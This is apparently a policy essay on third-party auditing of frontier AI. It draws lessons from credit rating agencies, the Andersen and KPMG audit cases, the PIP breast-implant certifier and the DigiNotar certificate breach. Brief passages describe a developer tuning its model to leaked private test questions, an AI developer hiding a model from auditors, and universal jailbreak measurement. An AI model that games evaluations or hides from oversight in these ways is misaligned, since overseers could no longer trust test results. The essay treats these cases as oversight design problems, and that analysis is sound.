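For decades, the agency A.M. Best dominated ratings of American insurers' ability to pay claims. S&P entered the market in the late 1980s. It had full ratings for only 25 property and liability insurers in 1992, but more than 250 by the end of the decade. In *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) used public data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year. They found that S&P required insurers to be safer than A.M. Best did for a similar grade. A second test that accounted for insurers choosing whether to seek an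 S&P rating gave the same result.

Doherty and colleagues argue that an insurer would pay for a tougher rating because each existing grade covers a wide range of risk. Suppose A.M. Best gives the same grade to insurers with a yearly insolvency risk of anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. Customers would then treat an insurer with a risk of 0.6% as if it had the group's average risk of 1%. That insurer will pay for a second rating only if weaker insurers in the group cannot get the same one, so it has no reason to buy one from a lenient new agency.

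This works when customers care about differences within a grade. Companies that buy insurance often do, and their brokers may not recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rates below A−. The law also didn't require insurers to get any particular agency's approval, and S&P faced no regulatory barrier to entry. A.M. Best responded by disclosing more information.

An entrant can also be strict because the companies it rates don't pay it. Han Xia (2014) studied Egan-Jones, which for years earned its income from investors. He found that after Egan-Jones began to cover a company, S&P's ratings of that company responded more to changes in credit risk than before, and S&P's rating changes gave investors more information. Xia attributes this to S&P's concern for its reputation, since investors could now see when a less conflicted agency had noticed a problem first. But Egan-Jones chose which companies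 to cover, so other changes at those companies could explain part of the improvement.

| Entrant and market | Who paid the entrant | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch, corporate bonds | Issuers | Incumbents' ratings rose and predicted default less well | Becker and Milbourn |
| Fitch, corporate bonds | Issuers | No relation between Fitch's share and rating levels | Bae and colleagues |
| S&P, insurers | Insurers | Entrant applied stricter standards | Doherty and colleagues |
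| Egan-Jones, companies rated by S&P | Investors | S&P's ratings became more informative | Xia |

Different entrants can have different effects, even in the same market. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share and lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did, though DBRS seemed relatively lenient. Pressure from regulators weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

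Investors who pay for ratings are not neutral either, since those who own a bond prefer a high rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned toward their clients' positions, although less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

### Ten agencies, of which three matter

Congress tried to open the market in 2006 with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act, which replaced the SEC's informal choices with a registration process. After the crash, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased oversight and told federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules. Congress also had the SEC study assigning rating agencies to issuers.

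The number of recognized agencies reached ten, but their market changed little. At the end of 2023, S&P, Moody's and Fitch had 94.15% of all outstanding ratings, down from 98.8% in 2007, according to the SEC (2025). They also earned 91.9% of the recognized agencies' revenue. In Britain, the three had a combined share of about 92% in 2024, according to the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*.

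| Type of rating, end of 2023 | S&P | Moody's | Fitch | Other seven combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government securities | 55.2% | 33.5% | 10.2% | 1.1% |
| Corporate issuers | 43.5% | 26.1% | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| Financial institutions | 39.3% | 25.4% | 24.0% | 11.4% |
| Asset-backed securities | 20.2% | 27.5% | 19.5% | 32.8% |
| Insurers | 31.6% | 12.3% | 14.7% | 41.4% |

The SEC's figures imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,670 for all ratings, compared with the 3,495 that Doherty and colleagues report from SEC data published in 2008. By this measure, the market had become slightly more concentrated even though the smaller agencies had gained market share, because S&P alone had half of all ratings. Without government securities, the index drops to about 2,300, still well above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

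Private rules help keep the market concentrated. An opinion piece in Open Banker criticizes bond indexes and investment mandates that accept only the largest agencies. Many mutual funds, pension plans and insurers require a rating from S&P or Moody's, regardless of how other recognized agencies rate the bond. Regulators can remove rating requirements from their own rules more easily than from thousands of private contracts.

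Investors also learn less from registration than they might assume, and the SEC warns that it is not a "seal of approval." The law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so its examiners check whether an agency follows its own procedures and manages conflicts of interest.

The examiners still find serious problems. At one small agency, a senior employee involved in sales discussed with an analyst the need to act on numerous ratings, and the agency then called an unscheduled meeting to act on them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings. SEC staff thought that another small agency's performance measures for analysts rewarded speed regardless of quality. If an accreditor of AI auditors had similarly limited powers, it could discover that Calder's auditor paid its staff badly designed bonuses, but it could not object if the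 auditor's chemistry test was poor.

Smaller agencies have gained the most in private ratings, which only the issuer or selected investors see. State insurance rules still make these ratings valuable. The NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, adopted a rule in 2004 that converts a recognized agency's rating directly into the grade insurers use for their reserves. Private ratings accounted for 8,229 of the securities filings the NAIC reviewed in 2024, up from 3,879 a year earlier, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Small and medium-sized agencies issued more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers used.

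These ratings combine several of the conditions that worry theorists. The products are complex, a good grade saves the insurer capital, and outsiders cannot see the rating. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, that ratings of private loans may be "systemically" inflated. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, released the article with other documents on private ratings.

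A rater that improves a market when it enters may need close supervision a decade later. Egan-Jones, the strict outsider in Xia's study, is now one of the two largest issuers of insurers' private ratings. It reported 14,249 ratings and 20 analysts at the end of 2023, or about 710 ratings per analyst. S&P had about 100 per analyst, excluding its government ratings, though some ratings take more work than others. In March 2026 the SEC questioned whether Egan-Jones had the resources to rate government debt and asset-backed securities "with integrity," according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). In August the SEC turned down its application, and Egan-Jones responded with a plan for gaining registration.

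### AI audits have no default rate

Becker and Milbourn could tell that ratings had worsened because a default is a clear event and they had thousands of ratings to compare. Nothing similar exists for AI audits. If an auditor passes Calder's model and no disaster follows, the model may have been safe, or nobody may have tried to misuse it. Calder will probably replace the model before anyone finds out which is true.

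There are also too few cases to judge an auditor by its record. If Calder and its five rivals each release four models a year, an auditor who examines them all makes 24 judgments. Suppose that 5% of the models a good auditor passes later turn out to have a serious flaw, compared with 10% for a bad auditor. If both passed all 24 models, the good auditor would have a clean year, with no serious flaws discovered later, 29% of the time and the bad one 8% of the time. One clean year would be weak evidence that an auditor is good, and over several years the auditor's methods and the models would both have changed.

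Bond yields provide a second check on credit ratings, because investors with money at stake judge each borrower themselves. AI audits have no equivalent yet. Insurance prices might become one if insurers covered enough of the risk and had the information to price it.

The reputation argument is weaker for the same reason. In the inequality above, honesty depends on $q$, the chance of exposure. Bond ratings already have a low $q$ because companies may take years to default. For an AI auditor who overlooks a rare danger, $q$ could be close to zero. But an AI failure could be public enough to ruin the auditor, whereas a single corporate default would not ruin S&P. A very large penalty can offset a low $q$, but only if the auditor believes the failure could happen.

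A frontier auditor also has far fewer possible clients than a rating agency. S&P loses little of its income when one company leaves, but an auditor with three of the six companies as clients would lose a third. Jiang and colleagues found inflated ratings where the expected fees were high, so this dependence is a reason for concern even if the auditors are sincere.

A second AI auditor could behave more like Fitch or more like S&P among the insurers, depending largely on what its report is for. The White House accord calls for each company to have an outside auditor, and a company that only wants to meet that commitment has no reason to pay for a stricter one. But a bank choosing between Calder's model and a rival's might consider which had passed the harder audit. The safer company would then have a reason to buy the harder audit, provided it produced a grade and not only a pass.

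Some audit judgments can be checked within weeks. UK AISI already measures how many hours its testers need to find a universal jailbreak. If Calder's auditor published a forecast of that number before release, other testers could try to beat it. After a few dozen forecasts, customers could start comparing auditors by their records.

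## What happened when accounting firms became too few to lose?

None of the three big rating agencies has ever collapsed, but one of the five largest accounting firms did in 2002, and regulators have worried ever since about losing another.

Accounting firms audit *financial statements*, the reports of a company's profits, assets and debts. US law requires any company that sells shares to the public to have an independent accountant check these reports. The company pays the accountant, much as bond issuers pay for their ratings.

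### Eight firms become five

In the 1980s, eight firms could audit the world's largest companies. Mergers then reduced them to five, according to *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Two mergers in 1989 created Ernst & Young and Deloitte & Touche, and another in 1998 created PricewaterhouseCoopers. The firms' clients were expanding abroad and wanted auditors with offices in the same countries. New computer systems and training were expensive, and a partnership can't sell shares to the public to pay for them.

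Ernst & Young and KPMG also planned to merge in 1997. They dropped the plan after the Justice Department objected that the largest companies already had few auditors to choose from, as GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) recounts. If they had merged, the collapse of Arthur Andersen would have left three big firms instead of four.

### How Arthur Andersen disappeared

Andersen audited Enron, a Houston energy company that hid debts and overstated its profits. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. The total was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The firm could have afforded to lose Enron, but the Houston partners who ran the account had much more at stake.

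Andersen approved Enron's accounts year after year. In the autumn of 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated several years of profits, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. By then, Andersen employees had destroyed many of their Enron documents. On March 7, 2002, a federal grand jury indicted the whole firm for obstruction of justice over the destroyed documents, not over the quality of its audits.

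The indictment itself drove away many of Andersen's roughly 2,400 public clients before the verdict. The SEC suspends convicted felons from practicing before it, so a conviction would end the firm's work for public companies. A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in May 2005, too late to save the business.

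GAO traced 1,085 clients that left Andersen between October 2001 and December 2002. Most went to Deloitte & Touche, Ernst & Young, KPMG or PricewaterhouseCoopers, now known as the Big Four.

| Client's assets | Moved to a Big Four firm | Moved to a smaller firm |
|---|---|---|
| Over $5 billion | 85 | 1 |
| $1 billion–$5 billion | 180 | 5 |
| $500 million–$1 billion | 111 | 5 |
| $100 million–$500 million | 291 | 26 |
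| Under $100 million | 271 | 110 |

The 147 clients that chose smaller firms spread out among 52 of them, so none gained enough business to become a fifth large firm. Many of Andersen's partners and staff joined the Big Four too, and most of its British practice went to Deloitte. A client that followed its old audit team therefore had much the same people checking its books under a different firm's name.

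The SEC gave Andersen's clients extra time to file their accounts, and the market kept working. But the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rose to 2,566, above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. GAO could not establish how much influence the Justice Department's competition officials had on the decision to indict Andersen.

### Why no fifth firm grew

Auditing a large multinational company can take hundreds of people. A smaller firm needs that many people to win such a client but cannot afford to keep them without one. In 2002 KPMG, the smallest of the Big Four in the United States, had more than five times as many people as Grant Thornton, the next largest firm.

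Merging the smaller firms would not have solved this. GAO simulated a merger of the five largest firms below the Big Four, assuming that clients chose auditors on price alone. The new firm's share of clients would rise from 8.6% to 11.2% if it became as efficient as the Big Four, but fall to 4.5% if it became no more efficient. In GAO's later survey, 74% of smaller firms had no interest in taking on more large clients, partly because a lawsuit over a single one could ruin a small auditor.

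From 2002 to 2006, the Big Four's share of companies with revenue under $100 million fell from 44% to 22%, while their share of companies with revenue over $1 billion stayed at 98%. The split has lasted. Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?* reports that the Big Four audit about half of all SEC-registered companies but 89.5% of the large ones. The total number of audit firms therefore doesn't show how few can take the biggest clients.

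### Punishing a firm the market needs

If one of $n$ equal firms closes, each of the others must take on $1/(n-1)$ more work. That is 14% more with eight firms, 33% with four and 50% with three.

Clients can run out of choices even sooner. GAO imagines an oil company that wants to replace its auditor, one of the Big Four. A second firm already does the company's internal auditing, so independence rules exclude it. A third serves only small oil companies. The fourth probably knows it is the only candidate, so it can charge what it wants.

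In *Competition in the Audit Market*, Gerakos and Syverson estimated what American companies would lose if one of the Big Four closed. They inferred how much companies value each auditor from which auditors they hire. Losing the option to hire one firm would cost clients $1.2–1.8 billion a year, and weaker competition would add $0.3–0.5 billion in fees. Together, these losses equal 14–21% of the $11 billion that public companies paid for audits in 2010. The estimate leaves out effects on investors, who might gain from the closure of a bad firm.

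These costs make it hard for a government to punish a large firm severely. GAO warned in 2003 that the firms might come to believe they were "too few to fail" and take more risks. It suggested punishing the responsible partners and employees where possible, instead of the whole firm.

The government soon had to decide whether to prosecute KPMG. From 1996 to 2003 the firm sold tax shelters, artificial transactions that created paper losses that rich clients could deduct from their income. The shelters produced at least $11 billion in false losses and cost the government at least $2.5 billion in taxes, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). In August 2005 KPMG admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million, close two tax practices and accept an outside monitor for three years. In return, prosecutors deferred the criminal charge, and a court dismissed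 it in January 2007 because KPMG had complied with the agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*.

The payment included $128 million for the fees KPMG had earned on the shelters. Suppose a firm expected to earn $128 million from a similar scheme and pay $456 million if the government caught it. The scheme would make money on average unless the chance of getting caught exceeded 28%. The threat of closure would change that calculation only if the firm believed the government would carry it out. Individual partners would also have to consider the risk of prison.

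### Did officials fear a market with three firms?

People often cite the KPMG settlement as proof that the firms had become too few to fail, and there is good evidence for part of this claim. New York prosecutors had recommended criminal charges, but senior Justice Department officials worried about another accounting firm's collapse, according to unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Charges Weighed in KPMG Tax Case*. KPMG's lawyer encouraged that worry by telling the deputy attorney general that an indictment would start a "death spiral" and disrupt the national economy, according to meeting notes described in the ABA Journal's *Posturing Shown in KPMG Notes*. Judge Lewis Kaplan later wrote in *United States v. Stein* that the government had "threatened to indict, and thus to destroy" the firm.

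It is much less clear that officials were thinking about the number of firms. In *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference* (2005), Gonzales spoke of innocent workers and the national economy but did not mention Andersen or the prospect of a Big Three. Rediff's *Tax fraud* (2005) attributed the settlement to fear that thousands of people would lose their jobs, as had happened at Andersen.

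Prosecutors were also making such deals with companies in other industries. They signed 23 with major American corporations from 2002 to 2005, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, and no major company caught in accounting or securities fraud had been convicted since Andersen. Most of those companies had plenty of competitors. Andersen's collapse may simply have taught prosecutors to avoid destroying large employers. The Supreme Court's ruling in May 2005 also gave them a legal reason for caution.

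So fear of another collapse very probably shaped the settlement, while fear of a three-firm audit market is a reasonable guess.

Nine people faced charges when the settlement was announced, and more did later, which seemed to follow GAO's advice to hold individuals responsible. But prosecutors had also used the threat of indictment, which was too dangerous to carry out, to press KPMG to stop paying its employees' legal fees. Kaplan dismissed the charges against some of the employees because of this pressure. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2008, as the Washington Legal Foundation's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Indictments Due to Prosecutorial Misconduct* (2008) describes.

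### Fees are easier to measure than quality

Having fewer firms did not clearly make audits more expensive. One study in GAO's 2003 review found that the average fee, adjusted for inflation, fell from $3.4 million in 1989 to $2.8 million in 1997, after two of the big mergers. Fees rose sharply after 2000, but GAO's 2008 analysis found other causes. Companies that had to have a new audit of their financial controls paid about 45% more. Among the largest companies, those in industries whose audit markets were 10% more concentrated than average paid only about half a percent more.

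Low audit fees can be bad for investors, because a firm that makes little money on an audit has a reason to do less checking. Some experts told GAO that firms had sold audits cheaply in the 1980s and 1990s to win consulting work from the same clients.

GAO had more trouble measuring quality. One common test is whether auditors warn investors before a company goes bankrupt. From January 2001 to June 2002, auditors gave no warning in nearly half of 228 bankruptcies, although almost nine in ten of the companies showed at least two signs of financial stress. Auditors had also given no warning in about half of bankruptcies in earlier periods, including years when there were eight big firms.

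Most people who discussed audit quality with GAO for its 2008 study thought it had improved since Andersen's collapse. But many of them worked for companies that hire auditors, and a company may be happy with an audit that leaves investors uninformed.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was more critical in its 2019 study of the audit market. The Big Four audited 97% of the country's largest listed companies and earned at least three-quarters of their revenue from other services. The CMA thought this other work diluted their focus on audit quality. This argument about incentives does not show how much better audits would be with six or eight big firms.

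### Bad audits come in clusters

A firm's overall reputation can hide large differences between its offices. In *The contagion effect of low-quality audits*, Francis and Michas (2013) found that when a client of one office had overstated its profits and later had to correct them, that office's other clients also had less reliable profit figures than clients of offices without such a failure. The difference lasted for up to five years.

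Poor audits may be the fault of individual auditors. In China, audit reports name the individual auditors, so researchers could follow them from client to client. *The contagion effect of low-quality audits at the level of individual auditors* found that auditors with one failed audit also did worse work for other clients. It found little evidence that their colleagues in the same office did worse work too. Offices in other countries may work differently. Both studies support GAO's preference for punishing the people responsible, since closing a whole firm also removes many good auditors.

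Other mistakes can spread beyond one office. In 2002 two firms audited 95% of the assets of listed American petroleum companies. GAO pointed out that if one firm dominates an industry, its reading of an accounting rule can become standard practice there. If that reading is wrong, the whole industry's accounts may be wrong in the same way, which would be a common-cause failure.

### Rotation, joint audits and separate businesses

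Some governments tried to make companies change auditors more often. About 95% of American companies kept their auditor each year in 2008–10, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Would it help to rotate the auditors*. At that rate, the average relationship lasts about 20 years. US law makes the lead partner on an audit step aside after five years but lets the firm stay. In 2016 the European Union began requiring banks, insurers and large listed companies to change firms as well.

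A new auditor may notice things that the old one had stopped questioning, but it also knows less about the company. Gerakos and Syverson estimate clients' losses from compulsory rotation in the United States at $2.4–3.6 billion with a ten-year limit and $4.3–5.5 billion with a four-year limit. These figures exclude any benefit to investors from better audits. Rotation also does not necessarily create more auditors. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* presents arguments that smaller firms get more chances to bid, but that big firms have more resources to win the bids.

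*Joint audits* give smaller firms a more direct way to start auditing large companies. Two firms share the audit of one company, and both sign the report. France has long required this for many companies, and in 2019 the CMA proposed it for most of Britain's largest companies, with at least one of the two firms from outside the Big Four. A smaller firm could then gain experience with a large client before it was able to audit one alone. But joint auditors divide the work, so they catch fewer mistakes than two firms that each do the whole audit.

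The third remedy is to keep auditing separate from consulting. Consulting grew from 11% of the big firms' revenue in 1975 to 45% in 1998. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling their audit clients some other services, such as bookkeeping and internal auditing. This removed one reason to please a client, but it also left large companies with fewer firms they could hire as auditors. However, a study described in Colorado State University's *Research sees shift in strategy among Big Four accounting consulting firms* suggests that the limits on consulting increased competition for audits.

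The KPMG case suggests another reason for separation. *Statement of Donald Nicolaisen, SEC Chief Accountant, Regarding KPMG LLP Agreement* (2005) notes that the tax shelters were unrelated to KPMG's audit practice. Yet an indictment could have brought down the auditor of more than a thousand public companies. If the tax business had been a separate company, prosecutors could have charged it with much less risk to the audits.

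Britain has moved partway toward this. Its regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, had the Big Four run their audit practices separately from their other businesses by 2024, though under the same ownership. The government chose a weaker version of joint audits, in which a smaller firm would audit part of a large company. It also promised a stronger regulator and announced a draft bill in July 2024, but dropped the bill in January 2026.

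### Who checks the auditors?

Before 2002, American accounting firms mostly reviewed each other. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the SEC. The board sets auditing standards and can discipline firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least every three years. Some proposals for AI would set up a similar body.

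Public inspection reports could help smaller firms prove their quality, but companies told GAO in 2008 that the PCAOB's reports were not much use for this. The PCAOB kept part of its findings secret, sometimes published late, and gave no overall grade. A company that knew nothing about a smaller firm therefore still had reason to choose a well-known one.

The PCAOB also had trouble keeping its inspection plans confidential. From 2015 to 2017, KPMG obtained lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. A former PCAOB employee brought information with him when he joined KPMG, and someone still at the board leaked more. KPMG staff improved the files on those audits before the inspectors saw them. KPMG reported the leak and dismissed the partners involved, and in 2019 the SEC fined it $50 million for this and for cheating on training exams.

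AI testers run a similar risk. If someone who knows the private questions in a government test takes a job at Calder, the company can prepare its model for those questions. Rotating the questions and choosing which systems to examine at the last moment would both help.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate's rules adviser objected to putting this in a budget bill, and Congress left it out of the final law. In July the SEC's chair pushed out the head of the PCAOB, and by early 2026 the SEC had replaced most of the board. The board's inspectors can keep working through such changes, but every large audit firm in the country depends on this one board for its standards and inspections.

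### An AI auditor with six possible clients

Andersen had thousands of clients, but Enron mattered so much to its Houston partners that they put the whole firm at risk. An AI auditor that worked equally for Calder and its five rivals would get 17% of its income from each, about 30 times the share that Andersen got from Enron. If Calder were its only client, Calder could close it by hiring another auditor. Most AI evaluators are also so small that they resemble a single office of an accounting firm. If bad work spreads within a team, such an evaluator may have no unaffected offices to rely on.

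In other ways, AI auditors are easier to replace than accounting firms. A new one does not need tens of thousands of employees around the world, and closing an old one would not put thousands of people out of work. The harder problem is finding the right specialists. OpenAI named only one outside organization that tested GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of dangerous biology, so even a very small evaluator can be hard to replace.

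The Big Four also get much of their protection from the law, which requires public companies to be audited. The White House accord is voluntary, so a developer whose auditor collapsed could still release its model. But suppose a law required an audit before release, and Calder and its rivals relied on two auditors with three clients each. If one auditor faked its results, banning it would double the other's workload and delay releases at three companies. A regulator might well settle for a fine and a monitor, as prosecutors did with KPMG.

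Each developer could reduce this risk by keeping a second auditor familiar with its systems, although that would cost money every year. The second auditor would also need good records of what the first had tested. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that without records made at the time, oversight begins too late. If the auditor holds the only copy of those records, it can destroy them, as Andersen did with its Enron files.

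## What happens when a shared certifier fails?

Investors can discount a credit rating or an audit report that they distrust, but a certifier's approval is closer to all-or-nothing. Approval can allow a product to be sold in dozens of countries, and without it the product often can't be sold at all. Certifiers and similar shared bodies have missed frauds and design flaws, been hacked, nearly lost their funding and fallen years behind with their work, with consequences ranging from a day of anxiety to hundreds of deaths.

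### A fraud that eight inspections missed

A *notified body' has to certify a risky medical device before a company can sell it in the European Union. Notified bodies are testing organizations, mostly private companies, that national governments designate. The manufacturer chooses one and pays it. A certificate from any of them lets the manufacturer sell the device in every EU country, so a Spanish patient may depend on a German certifier that German officials approved and a French manufacturer hired.

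Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German company TÜV Rheinland in 1997. PIP declared that it used medical silicone gel but filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's design documents and inspected its quality system, the procedures a factory follows to make each product correctly. Its auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never tested an implant, according to the facts German judges sent to the EU's Court of Justice.

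In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that PIP gave its auditors extensive paperwork about the declared gel and systematically hid the undeclared one. It also says the rules required a notified body to verify the manufacturer's procedures, "not to test the final products."

French inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. A British government review in 2012 found these implants two to six times as likely to rupture as others, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. Thousands of women had the implants surgically removed.

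American women largely avoided PIP's silicone implants because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes its own decisions, never approved them. After inspecting the factory in 2000, the FDA warned PIP about serious violations in how it made its saline implants. TÜV Rheinland continued to certify PIP for another decade.

Courts have since disagreed about whether the certifier should have caught the fraud. In 2013 a French court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay about $3,300 to each of 1,700 women. An appeals court cleared the company in 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay the money (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps once evidence suggests that a device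 may not comply. The court left liability to national judges, who apply different rules (Taylor Wessing, 2017).

France's highest court threw out the 2015 ruling in October 2018, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018). In May 2023 the court overturned all or part of several later judgments and sent the dispute to an appeals court in Lyon. French criminal courts convicted PIP's managers and treated TÜV Rheinland as one of their victims.

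TÜV Rheinland's side had stated that it checked PIP's raw material records. The 2018 ruling rested partly on the judges' view that it should then have looked further, and might have noticed that PIP bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold, as Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains. An auditor could run a similar check on Calder by comparing the computing power it bought with the amount its disclosed training runs used. A large gap might reveal a hidden model, even if every document about the disclosed models was in order.

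### The reform that left too few certifiers

The PIP case heavily influenced the EU's new medical device rules, as Mezher (2017) notes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*. In 2013 national authorities and the European Commission began inspecting notified bodies jointly. Some bodies lost their designation and others gave it up, reducing their number from about 80 to fewer than 60. A 2017 regulation then required the remaining bodies to reapply under stricter criteria. It also requires them to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and to test sample products.

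The first notified body qualified under the new regulation in January 2019. Only about 20 had qualified by May 2021, when the rules took effect after a one-year pandemic delay. Manufacturers needed new certificates even for devices they had sold for years, and some products needed a notified body for the first time.

In January 2023 the Commission published figures that showed how badly the numbers fitted together:

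| Notified bodies and certificates | Number |
|---|---|
| Notified bodies qualified under the new regulation | 36 |
| Applications received by October 2022 | 8,120 |
| New certificates issued by October 2022 | 1,990 |
| New certificates expected by May 2024 | About 7,000 |
| Old certificates due to expire from January 2023 to May 2024 | About 21,400 |

The forecast implied about 260 new certificates a month. At that pace, replacing 21,400 old certificates one for one would have taken almost seven years, but the manufacturers had 17 months. Some planned to combine certificates or drop products, but replacing even half the old certificates would have taken more than three years.

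In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, provided the manufacturer applied by May 2024. It had already delayed parallel rules for diagnostic tests. Those rules raised the share of tests that needed a notified body from about 8% to about 80%, but only six bodies had qualified to certify them at the time.

FedRAMP's queue mostly delayed new services, but this one threatened products that hospitals already used. Doctors warned that manufacturers were abandoning devices with few buyers, such as catheters for newborns with heart defects, because a new certificate cost more than the product earned. The extensions kept such devices available, but also let devices with certificates from the old system stay on sale as late as 2028, 18 years after inspectors found PIP's silicone.

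The stricter requirements answered a real failure, and the EU was right to act against weak certifiers. But it should have tied the deadline for manufacturers to the number of qualified certifiers instead of a calendar date. About 50 bodies had qualified by 2025, six years after the first. A law requiring Calder and its rivals to obtain an audit from a newly accredited auditor could cause the same shortage, though six developers would need far fewer auditors than thousands of device makers do.

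### One break-in endangers every website

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate that ties the site's address to a cryptographic key. Companies called *certificate authorities* issue these certificates, and every browser relies on a list of trusted authorities. In 2011 nearly any authority on the list could issue a working certificate for nearly any website. A certificate in Google's name from DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority, could fool a browser even if Google was not a DigiNotar customer. As Mikko (2011) explained in *DigiNotar Hacked by Black.Spook and Iranian Hackers*, a government or internet provider able to reroute traffic could use such a certificate to impersonate Google.

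The whole web was therefore about as safe as its weakest authority. If hackers have a chance $p$ of breaking into each of $m$ authorities in a year, independently, the chance that they get into at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If 100 authorities each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. More certifiers made the system less safe, for the same reason that more auditors make a false pass more likely when Calder needs only one favorable report.

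*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs the attack on DigiNotar. The intruder entered DigiNotar's network on June 17, 2011, reached the servers that issue certificates on July 1 and created the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, when its staff repaired an automatic check that had stopped working. It revoked the false certificates it found and brought in a security firm, but missed one for Google. By the end of July its employees believed they had contained the break-in.

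DigiNotar kept the breach secret, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). The public learned of it on August 28, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a browser warning on a Google forum. His browser, Chrome, ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, and the DigiNotar certificate failed it. Without that check, the attack might have gone on much longer.

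Someone used a false DigiNotar certificate against visitors from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, and probably intercepted Gmail traffic. Hoogstraaten and colleagues listed 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar stored on servers the intruder controlled.

The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on September 3, and most browser makers that had not yet done so followed. A court declared the company bankrupt on September 20. Most Dutch government websites had depended on DigiNotar, but Virus Bulletin's *Iranians spied on using rogue DigiNotar certificates* (2011) reported only minor problems over the first weekend, such as local councillors who could not log in to their webmail. Other authorities could issue replacements, and DigiNotar's last government certificates were gone by September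 28, but replacing certificates could not help the Iranians whose messages had already leaked.

### Public logs that expose false certificates

Google engineers responded with *Certificate Transparency*, which became a published technical specification in 2013. It works in four steps:

1. The authority sends each new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate.
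3. The browser rejects any certificate that lacks these timestamps.
4. Website owners search the logs for certificates in their name that they never ordered.

Outsiders can also check the logs. A log condenses each certificate into a short code called a hash, then combines the hashes in pairs until one hash represents the entire list. If the log's operator alters or deletes an old entry, the final hash changes. To prove that a particular certificate is among $n$ entries, the operator needs to supply only about $\log_2 n$ hashes, or about 30 for a billion certificates. An operator could still show different lists to different people, so observers have to compare the final hashes they receive.

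With this system, Google could have spotted DigiNotar's false certificate within about a day of its creation, seven weeks before the forum post. If the attacker had kept the certificate out of the logs, browsers would have refused it. In 2018, Chrome began requiring all new certificates to be logged.

Later cases exposed two limits. In 2015 the logs helped Google discover that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's addresses without permission. Browsers had dropped DigiNotar within days, but so many websites used Symantec that Chrome did not finish removing the company's old certificates until October 2018. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare admitted that it had overlooked a dozen unauthorized certificates for its 1.1.1.1 service, the oldest from February 2024. They were in the public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring had failed to flag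 them.

A public register of AI audits could work in a similar way. If auditors had to register every engagement before they started, Calder could not withhold unfavorable reports without anyone noticing. But a register would be worse at exposing wrong reports. Google can recognize a false certificate at once because it knows which ones it ordered. Nobody has a list of dangerous AI models to check audit reports against.

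### One contract behind 530 organizations

Security teams need a common name for each software flaw so they know they are discussing the same one. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program has supplied these names since 1999. More than 530 software companies, research groups and national agencies can assign them, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). But the nonprofit MITRE runs the program under a contract with a single sponsor, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

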